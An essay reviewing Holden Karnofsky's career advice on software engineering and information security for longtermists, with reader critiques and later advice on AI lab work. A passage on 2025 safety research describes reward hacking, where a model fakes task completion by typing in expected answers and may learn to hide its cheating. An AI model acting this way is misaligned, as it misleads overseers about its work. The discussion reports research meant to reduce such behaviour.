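# Holden Karnofsky's advice on software engineering and information security careers for longtermists

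## What Karnofsky advised in 2021 and how readers responded

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy, one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works at Anthropic, an AI lab that builds leading AI models, on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he has disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

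On 4 June 2021, Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, posted *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money (Karnofsky, 2021). He wrote it for readers who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. He organised the advice around "aptitudes", kinds of skill that someone can build in many jobs, including jobs with no link to effective altruism, and later use on several different problems.

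Karnofsky contrasted this with two more familiar ways of planning a career. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, tended to recommend "paths", meaning particular roles on particular problems. Other people first decide which cause matters most, such as AI safety, and then look for a way to work on it. Karnofsky saw value in both and thought people should try several approaches. He also said he had spent much less time on the subject than 80,000 Hours had.

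Karnofsky's main complaint about paths and causes was that they give poor feedback. Whether a job is open in a field in a given year is partly luck, so someone who fails to get one learns little about their own ability and has no obvious next step. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview released later in 2021, he said that someone who does well in the first year of a 20-year plan still knows very little about year 15. By contrast, he said, a project manager who keeps getting promoted has decent evidence of improving, and will still have the skill if they change employer, cause or worldview. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why progress on an aptitude should be easier to judge, Karnofsky answered that he wasn't really sure why he thought so, and relied instead on how the alternatives looked when he imagined himself at the start of a career.

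### The two technical entries

The post's nine entries are organisation building, politics and bureaucracy, research on core longtermist questions, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security and academia. Software engineering fits the framework well because programmers can take their skills from one industry to another. Karnofsky acknowledged that information security fits less well, since he saw little difference between an aptitude and a path in that field or in academia.

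Karnofsky gave three reasons why software engineering might serve longtermist goals. AI labs wanted engineers, and he thought the demand might be growing. Some engineers worked directly on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and he listed Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as having such roles. Others helped to build large systems such as the language model GPT-3 or AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. He considered this second kind of work "at least arguably" good if the lab put reducing AI risk above its other goals, was cautious about publicising and deploying its systems, and invested heavily in studying them.

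The second reason was that any organisation doing heavy analysis needs programmers. He had politics in mind, and possibly biosecurity, though he knew of no examples there yet. The third was that software pays well, especially for people who join successful startups early, so it suits people who want to donate. It is also probably a useful background for founding a technology company.

He gave as examples Catherine Olsson and Tom Brown, who had both worked as engineers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Anthropic. Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, is also on his list of labs. That connection is relevant, though he was hardly steering people to one employer, since the list includes three other organisations.

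Karnofsky suggested that people starting out attend a coding school such as App Academy or Lambda School. After that, he thought nearly any software job would build their aptitude for software engineering, and the more talented their colleagues, the better. He thought roles at DeepMind or OpenAI probably required being in the top few percent of people in those coding programmes.

The security entry is much shorter. Karnofsky described the work as keeping information safe from unauthorised access or modification. He divided it into research on what attacks are possible in theory and how to defend against them, and practical work inside a company, which involves defining what needs protection, finding solutions that people will accept, then rolling them out and supporting them. The entry's longest passage quotes a 2019 post by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who thought that security expertise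 might be crucial for reducing catastrophic risks from AI and biology. Karnofsky added only one sentence to their argument, saying that he broadly agreed.

He named nobody as an example, because as far as he knew few effective altruists had advanced security careers. He briefly suggested that security work at any company, or research in any part of the field, could be a good way in. He guessed that the best jobs were at large technology companies for which security is crucial: Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Facebook and above all Google. He did not include AI labs among the employers he recommended for training. The claims that labs need security staff more than other organisations do, or more than they need other kinds of staff, come from later advice and do not appear in the 2021 entry.

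In both entries, Karnofsky referred readers to the test of progress he had written for organisation building, which amounts to asking how well someone is performing by ordinary standards. Raises, promotions and performance reviews count as evidence. He thought one of the best signs is that close colleagues are enthusiastic and would give a glowing reference, provided the colleagues and the employer are themselves impressive. He added that early in a career, performing well matters more than believing in the employer's mission, as long as the work is reasonably enjoyable and sustainable. The mission should count for more later, once a person knows their strengths and has stopped growing quickly.

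The test deliberately leaves out whether the work helps anyone. A programmer who has been promoted twice at an advertising company and is admired by colleagues would pass. Karnofsky also gave engineers and security specialists no time frame for judging their progress, though he thought communicators could get a good idea of how they were doing within two or three years, and that a year of full-time effort should be enough for an excellent independent researcher to show results. The only concrete threshold in either entry is being in the top few percent of a coding school, and it applies to only two employers.

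### How to choose

Karnofsky expected readers to ask which aptitude does the most good, but he mostly declined to rank them. He thought the differences in impact within an aptitude were probably much larger than the differences between aptitudes. In his view, an outstanding person in any of the nine has enormous expected impact, while someone struggling to keep a job in a theoretically important role probably has less than a solid performer elsewhere. He believed some aptitudes do more good than others at the same level of success, but called his guesses about which ones "pretty wild" and sensitive to changes in the world.

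Karnofsky's first rule of thumb was to minimise N, the number of people who are more in demand for the aptitude than you are, or less formally, to do what you will succeed at. The second was to take intuitions and feelings seriously, though he didn't think instincts about work were usually correct. He reasoned that getting good at something takes years, that people stick with work they enjoy, and that they learn faster when they follow their curiosity, even if it leads them into work they later leave.

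The result of applying the first rule to the two technical entries depends on whom one counts. In the whole labour market, N is large for nearly everyone in both fields. But Karnofsky's remark about the lack of advanced security careers implies that N was small for security among people a longtermist organisation might hire. A fairly good security specialist would therefore have faced less competition than a fairly good programmer, though Karnofsky did not draw that conclusion himself.

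On the podcast he defended the rule by saying that the job market is really unfair, because employers want incredible people far more than great ones, great ones far more than good ones, and so on down. Someone who chooses a cause over a better fit is betting that the predictable difference between causes outweighs the difference in how good they will become. He thought that bet usually fails or is at best close. Success also brings connections to other successful people, which are useful even if the skill never leads to a job on the problem one cares about.

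Wiblin asked why Karnofsky, who had just spent an episode arguing that AI might make this the most important century in history, would tell young people not to worry about which field they enter. Karnofsky replied that someone with two exciting job offers, one of them in AI, should take the AI job even if it was somewhat less exciting. But if the AI job was dull and taught nothing, he would choose the other. He said that if he had gone into AI at 23, he would not even have been working on deep learning, the approach behind today's systems. Wiblin also suggested that the need to know a field and its people is a barrier to entry, which makes skills less portable than Karnofsky's framework implies. Karnofsky accepted this for some work, such as policy advice, but said that biologists and physicists had become excellent AI scientists remarkably quickly.

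Another objection was that some people will never be exceptional at anything but could be good at something important. If they focus on whatever they do best, they might get neither the rewards of being exceptional nor an important problem to work on. Karnofsky worried about this only a little, because he thought being great still beats being good below the exceptional level. This reply is weaker than the rest of his case, because if the returns to skill are as steep at the top as he said, they are flatter lower down, where the choice of problem should matter relatively more.

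Karnofsky told Wiblin that it is hard for anyone to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice, and that his own came mostly from looking at people doing great things and asking how they got there. This method misses people who became excellent at something but never found a use for it. The post says these people can still donate, raise longtermist ideas with people they know, act as role models, and stay ready to change jobs late in their careers if an opening appears.

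Karnofsky ended the post by discouraging people from taking advice, by which he meant making a radically different decision because of what they think some particular person would want. He thought a career was too personal for that, and that a stranger knows too little about the reader's situation. He hoped the post would prompt discussion and offer points for people to weigh themselves.

### What readers made of it

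Many of the comments on the Forum were warm. A staff member at 80,000 Hours called the framework useful and agreed with the vast majority of what Karnofsky had written about which talents to develop. The staff member found it hard to say how far the two approaches disagreed and how far they only differed in emphasis, but suspected that Karnofsky put more weight on personal fit (how well someone is likely to do in a kind of work, compared with others who could do it). The staff member also conceded that 80,000 Hours' own five career categories were too high-level, and said it might adapt some of his material. The reply was not disinterested, since Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder at the time, as 80,000 Hours disclosed on the podcast. In a February 2024 post announcing a series on building skills, 80,000 Hours linked to Karnofsky's post.

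The most detailed challenge came from a commenter, Linch, who liked the post enough to share it with interns but doubted that conventional success was a good guide. Anecdotally, more than 60% of the longtermists Linch knew with doctorates from top programmes regretted finishing them, and more than 80% of those with medical degrees had similar regrets. Karnofsky replied in the comments on *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* that he had never meant to recommend collecting credentials. He was sceptical of advanced degrees by default, and for most aptitudes he had in mind signs like raises, promotions and good working relationships. His reply is convincing for the two technical entries, since neither recommends a degree.

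Linch also wondered whether a crisis over AI would reward people who were ready to drop everything for a short, intense period. Talented people who did this, Linch argued, had achieved much of the outlier success in areas such as early cryptocurrency trading and amateur forecasting during the pandemic. Karnofsky agreed that this works in new and neglected fields, including AI safety research at the time. But he expected many of the best opportunities in such a crisis to go to people who had spent years preparing, such as senior staff at AI labs or those with long experience of large AI models.

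Another reader was harsher. They had read the post about six months earlier and now judged it probably net-negative for their plans, because it had suggested they could carry on more or less as normal while polishing a few skills. They would have preferred to work out what the world needs and then build the skills for that, and they thought people should be suspicious of career advice that leaves them doing what they already intended to do. They also admitted to underinvesting in long-term skills since then, and thought the aptitude approach was probably right for many people. The criticism applies fairly strongly to the software entry, because telling working programmers that just about any programming job is good preparation gives them very little reason to change anything.

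A reader who was ambivalent about longtermism commented that most of the aptitudes would suit anyone trying to do good, and that only software engineering and information security seemed particular to longtermists. The reader asked why the whole post was addressed to longtermists. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking about longtermism most, that he found it the thorniest area for career choice, and that he hadn't wanted to claim the advice applied more widely than he knew. He regretted that the framing had felt unwelcoming. The reader was largely right about security, since Karnofsky's case for it rests almost entirely on catastrophic risks, with a well-paid career as a fallback. But two of his three reasons for learning to program, the demand from organisations that do heavy analysis and the money, would also hold for someone with no interest in the far future.

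## Becoming a software engineer for AI safety work

Karnofsky had told programmers that almost any programming job would be good preparation. Five months later, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, gave them a reason to move at once, writing in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) that a shortage of great engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work and that people at several other AI safety organisations felt the same. The post was also a job advertisement, which Jones promoted within a week to a mailing list for women in machine learning as a "long-form pitch for the role" (*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, 2021).

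An employer may exaggerate its own shortage of engineers, but Jones also told readers to apply to DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs safety experiments. In February 2022, Benjamin Hilton, who reviewed the career in 80,000 Hours' *Software engineering*, heard from many organisations that they had real difficulty hiring extremely talented engineers.

### What the work consists of

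Jones traced the demand for software engineers to GPT-3. Until OpenAI released that model in 2020, safety researchers could do little more than predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. They could then experiment on GPT-3, hoping that fixes for its faults would also work on more dangerous successors. The experiments needed hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of custom software, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size.

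Under the older division of labour, researchers wrote a rough prototype and engineers cleaned it up. Jones suspected that this view led good engineers to apply for research posts, where employers judged them on things other than their strengths. At Anthropic, even prototypes needed serious engineering, so the two jobs overlapped. Some of the purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and testing changes to the model's design. One of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets computers call one another's programs.

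According to Hilton's review, a single experiment on a very large model could cost millions of dollars, so an engineer who made it slightly more efficient saved a lot of money. Engineers also had to keep the results secure, because a finding that helps safety research may also help someone build unsafe AI.

In 2021 Karnofsky guessed that biosecurity would need programmers too, but he could not name an example. Hilton later named SecureDNA, which was building a worldwide system to screen orders for DNA sequences that someone could use to engineer a pandemic. Much of the work in the field was handling large amounts of data, usually in Python, and the organisations were so small that engineers had to put up with dull tasks. For data analysis more broadly, Hilton pointed to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems. Later in 2022, Ought's *AI safety needs great product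 builders* extended Jones's appeal to designers, product managers and founders.

By 2025 Karnofsky thought safety work had changed. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, he described the field of about 2016 as frustrating. People theorised about systems that didn't exist yet, or tried to persuade others to worry, and rarely knew whether it was working. Now, he said, someone could join an organisation, take on a defined problem, and find out whether they had solved it.

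Karnofsky's main example was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to appear to have done a task without doing it. A model asked to write an app, for example, might type in the expected answers. Engineers can try a remedy and measure whether the model cheats less. One remedy is to tell the model during training that such shortcuts are fine, so that training doesn't reward it for disobeying, and to tell it the opposite in real use. He said this apparently works to some extent. He admitted that a remedy might only teach a model to hide its cheating, but thought today's models were unreliable enough for researchers to put some bounds on that. He had once expected little from alignment research but now wanted to "shovel people into it".

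When Karnofsky set out his framework in 2021, his complaint about choosing a career by cause was that it gave people so little feedback. Engineers already working on safety now get plenty, but people still trying to get hired get little more than they did before.

### From first lessons to a safety job

Hilton proposed a cheaper first step than the coding schools Karnofsky suggested. A complete beginner can write a small Python program in under 20 minutes, then take an introductory course, and then build something with other people. Hilton also recommended coding bootcamps, and had advised many people who found junior jobs within a year that way. But he warned that some bootcamps were low quality, and that a computer science degree gives a better grasp of theory.

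One of Karnofsky's commenters recommended that people who could already code a little skip the bootcamp and try to get a job at nearly any technology company or startup, because the employer would spend months training them on problems more instructive than a bootcamp's toy exercises. The later history of Lambda School, one of the two bootcamps Karnofsky named, supports this advice. The school renamed itself BloomTech, and in 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau permanently banned it from consumer lending for hiding the cost of its student loans and inflating its job-placement rates.

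Karnofsky's only criterion for a first job was talented colleagues. Another commenter pointed out that improving existing software with Google's internal tools is quite different from building something from scratch. For people who wanted to do web development for effective altruist organisations, the commenter preferred a small, high-quality startup, but conceded that these are hard to identify.

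80,000 Hours leaned slightly the other way. Hilton thought that large technology companies probably offered the best training available, apart from practice on the job. New engineers there generally needed about two years to work independently and another two before they could advise colleagues and manage projects. They typically became senior engineers after five to eight years. Startups gave people responsibility sooner and a wider range of tasks, but often had fewer experienced engineers to learn from.

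These views conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different jobs. Jones wanted people with experience of distributed systems, in which many machines work on one task, and a large company is a good place to get it. A five-person non-profit needs someone who can build a whole product alone.

Jones also offered a more specific measure of progress than promotions and praise from colleagues, which was whether someone could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library, such as PyTorch, with a few weeks' work. Jones chose this test because it was close to what Anthropic's engineers did all day, and advised people to apply immediately if they could already pass it or could get there within a month or two.

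One reader noted that finding a worthwhile change for the test requires extensive knowledge of the library's shortcomings, and suggested that safety engineers publish a few practice problems instead. Another complained that "great" was vague. Jones replied that several engineers had tried seriously to define great software engineering and had ended up focusing on details at the expense of the whole. The test is still a better guide than Karnofsky's benchmark of being in the top few percent of a bootcamp, since anyone can try it at home.

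The last step, joining a lab or safety organisation, was easier than 80,000 Hours had once thought. Hilton no longer thought engineers needed a background in machine learning. Jones estimated that someone comfortable with calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in the equivalent of a few months' full-time work. Experienced engineers advised Hilton's readers to specialise in distributed systems, numerical computing or security. Jones planned a companion post on reaching the required standard, but found the subject much harder than expected and referred readers to 80,000 Hours instead.

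Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He saw "a substantial need for engineers" in safety research and expected it to grow. He had watched people move over from fields such as physics and succeed very quickly. He also warned that most people in alignment consider much of their colleagues' work useless at best, and suggested setting aside a day every few months to ask how one's own work is supposed to help.

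The two engineers Karnofsky cited as examples in 2021 did well. Tom Brown, first author on the GPT-3 paper, co-founded Anthropic. Catherine Olsson was first author on an influential 2022 Anthropic paper about how language models learn from patterns in their input. But both had worked at leading labs before he wrote, so their careers are weak evidence of the odds for someone starting at a coding school.

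### What one engineer might be worth

The obvious alternative for a good engineer is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours reported in early 2022 that engineers started on about $150,000 a year at Microsoft and $180,000 at Google, and that successful ones could earn over $500,000 after a few years. Typical pay in Britain, Germany, Canada and Japan was around 40% lower than in the United States.

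Hilton nevertheless thought that direct work would probably do more good, even for some people earning seven figures. Many organisations had budgets in the tens of millions of dollars. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued that the company's systems researcher could easily make it at least 10% more efficient. An engineer who makes an organisation with a $30 million budget 10% more effective adds about $3 million in value a year. Someone who earns $500,000 and donates half gives $250,000, a twelfth as much.

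The $3 million figure assumes that the job would otherwise have stayed empty. If the runner-up would have made the organisation 8% more effective, the engineer who took the job adds only the remaining 2%, or $600,000. This is the problem of replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same work. A commenter on Jones's post raised it by asking why Anthropic needed engineers who shared its concerns, when it seemed like a place that talented people would want to join anyway. Part of the answer may be that few engineers shared those concerns. Half of Jones's informal test for possible recruits was to ask for their thoughts on AI and the future.

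The organisation might also do harm. In the 2025 interview, Rob Wiblin suggested that some kinds of safety work might be 60% likely to help and 40% likely to hurt, looking back after a few decades. Karnofsky thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49 for the very long run, which is what motivates most longtermists. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, 60/40 odds reduce the $600,000 to $120,000, and 51/49 odds reduce it to $12,000.

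I would not put much weight on any of these totals.

The 10% figure described one role at a very young company and would be too high for a typical engineer at a lab with thousands of staff. The runner-up's 8% is only an illustration. Still, the exercise shows that the comparison with earning to give depends heavily on where the donations would go. Donating to AI safety carries the same risk of backfiring as working on it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people who want a smaller but reliably positive impact should perhaps choose farm animal welfare or global poverty.

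A Google engineering manager who replied to Hilton raised a more practical difficulty. They guessed that an early-stage effective altruist startup had about a 20% chance of surviving five years and being effective. They thought an engineer who left a top company for such a startup and returned after two years would lose about $2 million in lifetime earnings, and that a top performer who stayed had perhaps an even chance of donating more than $1 million a year late in their career. The manager called these figures intuitions, and they apply much less to large AI labs, which pay about as well as Google.

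### Whether engineers at labs speed up dangerous AI

Many people concerned about AI object to this path because engineers who make a lab more productive may also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Hilton called this a serious risk and couldn't say exactly which projects to avoid, though the experts he consulted expected most non-safety projects to do no harm. Recruiters could also misjudge an employer. One reader was surprised that *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* mentioned Cohere, a company building large language models, since its website covered only near-term harms and its team page listed nobody working on safety. The post no longer lists Cohere among the places to apply.

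In 2021 Karnofsky defended work on large models only at cautious labs that put safety first. Writing on Cold Takes in 2023, he conceded more, calling it "a pretty reasonable take" that jobs at AI companies outside safety and security do more harm than good. He still thought such a job could be worthwhile at an unusually careful company. An employee might also influence the company's decisions, but he generally advised against taking a job mainly to do so.

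By July 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic himself, and he defended the choice at length to 80,000 Hours. He believed that many of the people involved don't want to slow down at all, whereas critics imagine that every company would like to and races only because the others do. If everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he thought, progress would slow slightly, and the remaining companies would take up most of the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress, but thought this a bad trade because a leading company can do things that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, put pressure on them to look responsible, and tell the world what the most powerful models are doing.

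Karnofsky said he was "not exactly a neutral party" because he was married to Anthropic's president. He added that the marriage made Anthropic a better choice for him than for most people, since nobody would have regarded him as independent at a non-profit either. He didn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work at Anthropic.

Karnofsky's argument is a stronger case for Anthropic's existence than for any particular engineering job there. An engineer who tests models for hidden goals contributes directly to the benefits he described. One who speeds up training contributes mainly by keeping the company competitive, which helps only if the company keeps using its position for safety. Karnofsky believed Anthropic was doing so but said this might not last. Applicants therefore have to judge for themselves whether a given lab meets roughly the condition he set in 2021.

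### Engineers now that AI writes the code

The shortage Jones described no longer stands out as much. In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said that when 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations it considers impactful about their biggest talent shortages, many named operations, such as management, hiring and accounting. He said communications was another large gap and policy work still needed many people. He thought more technical researchers would still be great. METR, which tests what AI models can do, had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to start one or two a quarter.

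80,000 Hours now lists AI safety technical research and AI security among its top career paths, but not software engineering. It rates software engineering "sometimes recommended", meaning it will be the best option for some people who are an especially good fit. Engineers can still take either of the two listed paths, so the demotion is smaller than it looks.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's leadership has said that the company's model Claude writes most of its code. But the amount of code is a poor measure of what engineers achieve. It rises when a model writes ten lines where two would do, and it leaves out the hours people spend checking the result. A one-line correction that rescues a failed training run may be worth more than thousands of lines of new code.

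Todd thought that engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever. He compared them with radiologists, whom people have long expected AI to replace. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time analysing images, so automating that part makes them perhaps 20% or 30% more productive, and hospitals have kept hiring them. Society could also use far more software. But Todd expected this phase to end in each occupation once AI can do the whole job, and he advised people to move towards whatever is most valuable at the time instead of looking for a permanently safe job.

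This is more encouraging for experienced engineers than for beginners. In 2022, 80,000 Hours described junior engineers as spending about three years on small, clearly specified tasks with plenty of guidance, the kind of work AI now does best. Passing Jones's test is also weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2021, because a coding agent can do much of the work of fixing a bug in PyTorch. Being able to explain why the fix is correct, and what else it might break, is better evidence.

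For people who want to move into AI safety within months, Todd recommended a short course of reading on AI risk, then asking target organisations what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. He also suggested applying widely and completing a real piece of work to show employers. A working engineer could do all of this alongside a job, but a beginner would also have to learn to tell good code from bad, while AI does more of the tasks through which engineers used to learn this.

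## Entering information security, and why AI labs need it

Karnofsky based his 2021 case for information security on a post he quoted by two colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Zabel and Muehlhauser. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019) is about global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a disaster caused by AI.

### The argument from theft

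They argue that as AI systems become more capable and valuable, the leading projects will attract well-funded, persistent hackers backed by governments. Some will probably succeed unless highly skilled security teams stop them. Thieves might then be the first to use very powerful AI, and they may be more reckless or malicious than its developers. Theft would also speed up the race between AI projects, leaving less time for alignment research and testing.

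A footnote adds that even a lab with a comfortable lead may hurry if it thinks someone could steal its model during a long round of safety checks. If its leaders are confident that nobody can, they will probably be more willing to spend the time. This only applies when the lab is well ahead, because better security gives it no reason to slow down if a rival is a few weeks behind through its own efforts.

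In biology, the secrets are mostly ideas. A researcher studying defences against pathogens may list the gaps in order to close them, and a hacker who reads the list learns where the defences are weak. Zabel and Muehlhauser believed that some governments were still running bioweapons programmes, and they considered governments the most likely source of sophisticated cyberattacks. They also thought security experts could contribute to research, for example on new cryptographic methods that might let rival AI projects prove to one another what they were using their computers for.

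Large AI models are hard to protect partly because so many people and machines have access to them. The paper announcing GPT-3 had 31 authors, and the Linux kernel, just one piece of the software such projects run on, has more than 20 million lines of code. Attackers without government backing can sometimes exploit this. In 2020 hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates after tricking a few employees, and in 2022 a group that apparently included teenagers stole data from the chip designer Nvidia. Good ordinary security practice makes such attacks much harder. But an intelligence agency can also recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier's product, and it is an open question whether any company can reliably stop that.

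### Open Philanthropy's failed search

Zabel and Muehlhauser also wrote from experience. In February 2018 Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. This person would assess which protective measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, help grantees adopt them, and bring more people into the field. Sixteen months later it still hadn't found anyone.

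Senior people in the industry told Open Philanthropy that it was hiring in a seller's market. The best candidates could run large teams on interesting problems for six- or seven-figure pay, whereas Open Philanthropy's job carried less prestige and matched no standard title. Its staff didn't know the field well enough to judge candidates easily, and they were wary of revealing grantees' vulnerabilities to a new hire. They also worried that grantees would feel obliged to work with whoever their funder chose.

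One commenter had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. They guessed that $200 an hour or more would probably buy someone able to protect even an unusual set-up on Amazon's servers. The reply was that Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, who hadn't met its needs. It wanted something closer to a security officer, who could work out what attacks a government might try, design partly custom defences, and train people to use them.

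In an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), Karnofsky called the search the worst hiring nightmare he had ever seen. When he asked one security professional to look out for candidates, the person laughed, because everyone asked that and all the good people already had amazing jobs.

The search is fairly weak evidence about hiring at AI labs. Much of the difficulty arose because both the role and the employer were unusual, and a lab with an established security team could offer better-defined work among experienced colleagues. Still, every employer faced a shortage of security candidates.

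### How Karnofsky strengthened the claim

In February 2023, Karnofsky went well beyond his earlier sentence of agreement, writing on Cold Takes that security was plausibly as important as alignment "in terms of how much one more good person working on it will help". He also disagreed with people who thought labs could solve their key security problems just by hiring from the existing industry.

The comparison with alignment is about how much good one more person would do in each field. If most people worried about AI had already gone into alignment, an extra security specialist could do as much good as an extra alignment researcher, even if alignment were the larger problem.

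Karnofsky had doubts about the security industry for two reasons. From what he had seen, AI companies struggled to find good security staff, especially people who could weigh security against the need to get work done. He also thought AI might be unusually hard to protect. It is software, so it is much easier to steal than uranium, yet a government might consider it valuable enough to make an all-out effort to steal it, and the theft could be a global catastrophe. He acknowledged that there were plenty of capable security people, but most of them worked on other things. He expected that to change if AI became extraordinarily capable, but worried that it would then be too late. Unlike alignment researchers, newcomers to security could learn from a large profession outside AI.

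In the interview that July, Karnofsky explained that anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without paying to train it. They can also train it further and undo whatever the developer did to make it safe. Good alignment work therefore gives little protection once the weights are stolen.

Wiblin agreed with Karnofsky but tried to argue the other side. He suggested that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford. In that case, maybe labs should not train such models, or should train them inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Karnofsky replied that not training them would require everyone in the world to agree forever. He added that if the NSA can keep secrets, a company can probably learn to with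 a lot of effort, which is a reason to want more security people.

He also argued that security can be worth having even if it isn't perfect. If stealing a model is difficult, thieves may fail several times before they succeed, and by then the developer may have a better one. When AI is advancing quickly, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. Some thieves might also get caught, which would deter others if governments were willing to punish the theft.

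This argument about delay is the best part of Karnofsky's case, because it doesn't require a lab that no government can break into. But the delay helps only if the developer uses the time well. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wants more people to go into security, but accepts in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that this might increase other risks. A developer whose AI nobody can steal may end up with too much power, and a rival that can't copy the AI may be tempted to strike first.

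### Why not hire ordinary professionals?

Karnofsky said the objection he heard most was that security, unlike alignment, is an established profession, so AI companies should hire the best people in it. He answered that anyone who had tried to hire security staff knew how hard it was. Labs might one day be important enough to hire all the best people, but he thought that was still some way off. Even then, he said, a company can't add security quickly, because it depends on habits and a culture that take years to build.

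A reader raised a version of this objection under 80,000 Hours' January 2023 review of the career. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the review, argued that security specialists could have an outsized impact at an organisation whose cause they understood, because standard advice serves companies that want to make money and satisfy regulators. The reader thought this claim was crucial but surprising, and asked why organisations couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain how their needs differed.

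Bloomfield replied that good security takes a lot of judgement and is hard to measure, so contractors can easily do what they have always done and overlook what the client needs. In one case, a company with altruistic aims hired contractors to prevent a breach that might stop it achieving its mission. The contractors wrote policies of the kind that reassure business customers, and told staff "don't be the reason [company] loses a sale". The company had explained its motives clearly, but Bloomfield could see why the contractors hadn't taken the explanation literally, because plenty of companies claim to care about more than money.

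The other case was a conversation with the head of security at a large technology company about the harm that could follow if someone stole powerful AI from a startup. The head of security suggested, among other things, that AI labs buy insurance against cyberattacks. Bloomfield objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a language model to brainwash its citizens. The head of security's first reaction was that nobody could sue the lab for that, but they then agreed.

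These examples do not support Bloomfield equally. The contractors had heard the explanation and still got it wrong, but the security chief conceded the point within one conversation, roughly as the reader would have predicted.

The reader found the reply helpful but drew a different lesson from it. The reader argued that if experts mainly fail to understand the mission, a consultancy could show organisations how to choose and brief them, and relatively few people would need to learn security from scratch. The reader added that mental health also matters a great deal for doing good work, but that's no reason to tell many people to become psychiatrists.

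Someone else thought each organisation still needed one person with authority over security decisions and responsibility for the results. Another commenter on 80,000 Hours' review, with more than six years in the field, wanted heads of security who could tell a chief executive that stealing all the company's intellectual property would currently cost about $100,000, and then choose defences that employees could tolerate. Someone replied that people who can do this tend to be senior, and that effective altruists tend not to be.

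A consultancy would probably suit a small charity better than an AI lab, where staff make daily changes to the systems that need protecting. Still, the reader's point weakens the case for beginners. If the scarce quality is an understanding of the mission, an experienced professional can acquire it much faster than a beginner can acquire experience.

### From first lessons to a useful job

Bloomfield recommended that people test their fit by trying free practical exercises online or the introductory SANS Cyber Aces course. Enjoying figuring out how computer systems work is a good sign but not a requirement. When a commenter asked Zabel and Muehlhauser how much talent the work takes, the answer was closer to not having struggled with maths at school than to being exceptionally gifted. People also need to be comfortable keeping secrets for long periods. Because security staff are always asking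 colleagues to put up with extra steps, Bloomfield thought communicating well could matter as much as technical knowledge.

Beginners also have to decide which kind of security work they want to do. The commenter with six years' experience said that asking how to get into information security was like asking how to get into computers. They thought altruistic organisations mostly needed people who could use existing security products, and needed defenders more than attackers.

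The traditional route to a first security job is a degree in computer science or a similar subject, with courses in networks, operating systems and security. People who already know some IT can start on a help desk or in a junior software job and then move into security. Certificates such as CompTIA Security+ are optional, but may help applicants without a degree. Bloomfield preferred defensive jobs, such as security analyst or security engineer, to penetration testing, in which specialists break into a client's systems with permission. Testers learn a lot, but may not see how hard it is to get an organisation to adopt fixes.

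The best place to train is somewhere that already does security well. Zabel and Muehlhauser's best guess was a top team at Google or another large technology company, or perhaps a government agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ. Bloomfield added financial companies and specialist security firms.

One commenter on the 2019 post was less sure about government, expecting junior staff there to have less choice of problems and weaker mentoring. They advised looking for jobs that offer good technical mentors, real attacks to respond to, some practice at attacking systems, and experience getting non-technical colleagues to adopt security measures. They suggested firms such as Trail of Bits and NCC Group, and would avoid most startups because few value security. The reply was that government work with a high security clearance might teach people classified methods of defending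 against state hackers, and that contractors such as Raytheon offer similar work for better pay.

Security firms also vary in how much they teach. In *Information security: become a hacker, not a consultant*, a former security consultant reports learning mainly to make slides and get through administrative work faster, and recommends studying security independently instead.

At least one reader acted on the 2019 post straight away. They applied for a six-month internal rotation at Google as a security engineer and were due to start the following Tuesday. Another reader later asked where they had ended up, but nobody answered in the thread, so the example shows only that the post could change someone's plans.

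Bloomfield advised people to spend their first few years wherever they would learn fastest, and only then look for an employer whose work is important. Small organisations often can't train a junior specialist, and may have only one security post. Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended switching to information security only to people who could accept not finding a relevant job within the next couple of years.

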